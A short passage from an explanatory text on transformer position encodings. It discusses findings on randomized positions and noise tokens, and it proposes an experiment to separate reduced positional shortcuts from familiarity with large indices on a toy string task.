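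Ruoss and colleagues tested a version that hides the order by leaving out the sorting step. With sine and cosine encodings, accuracy at reversing a string fell from 75.6% to 52.8%, about the same as with no position encoding. The rule depends on the order, so a designer can't simply remove the order.

Varying the gaps between symbols, or adding a counterexample such as CAB, can break the particular link between position and answer that the shortcut uses. Familiarity with large indices is a separate benefit. In the noise-token experiment of Buzeta and colleagues, the network gained this familiarity but stayed mostly positional.

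The studies of random positions measured accuracy on longer inputs, so they do not show whether the networks relied less on position or only became familiar with large indices. To separate these effects, a researcher could train one network on the toy problem's restricted set with ordinary indices and another with random ones, then test both on long strings that start with B and have no two As in a row, and on short strings such as CAB. If random positions only make large indices familiar, the network trained with them will do better on the long strings and still turn CAB into ab.
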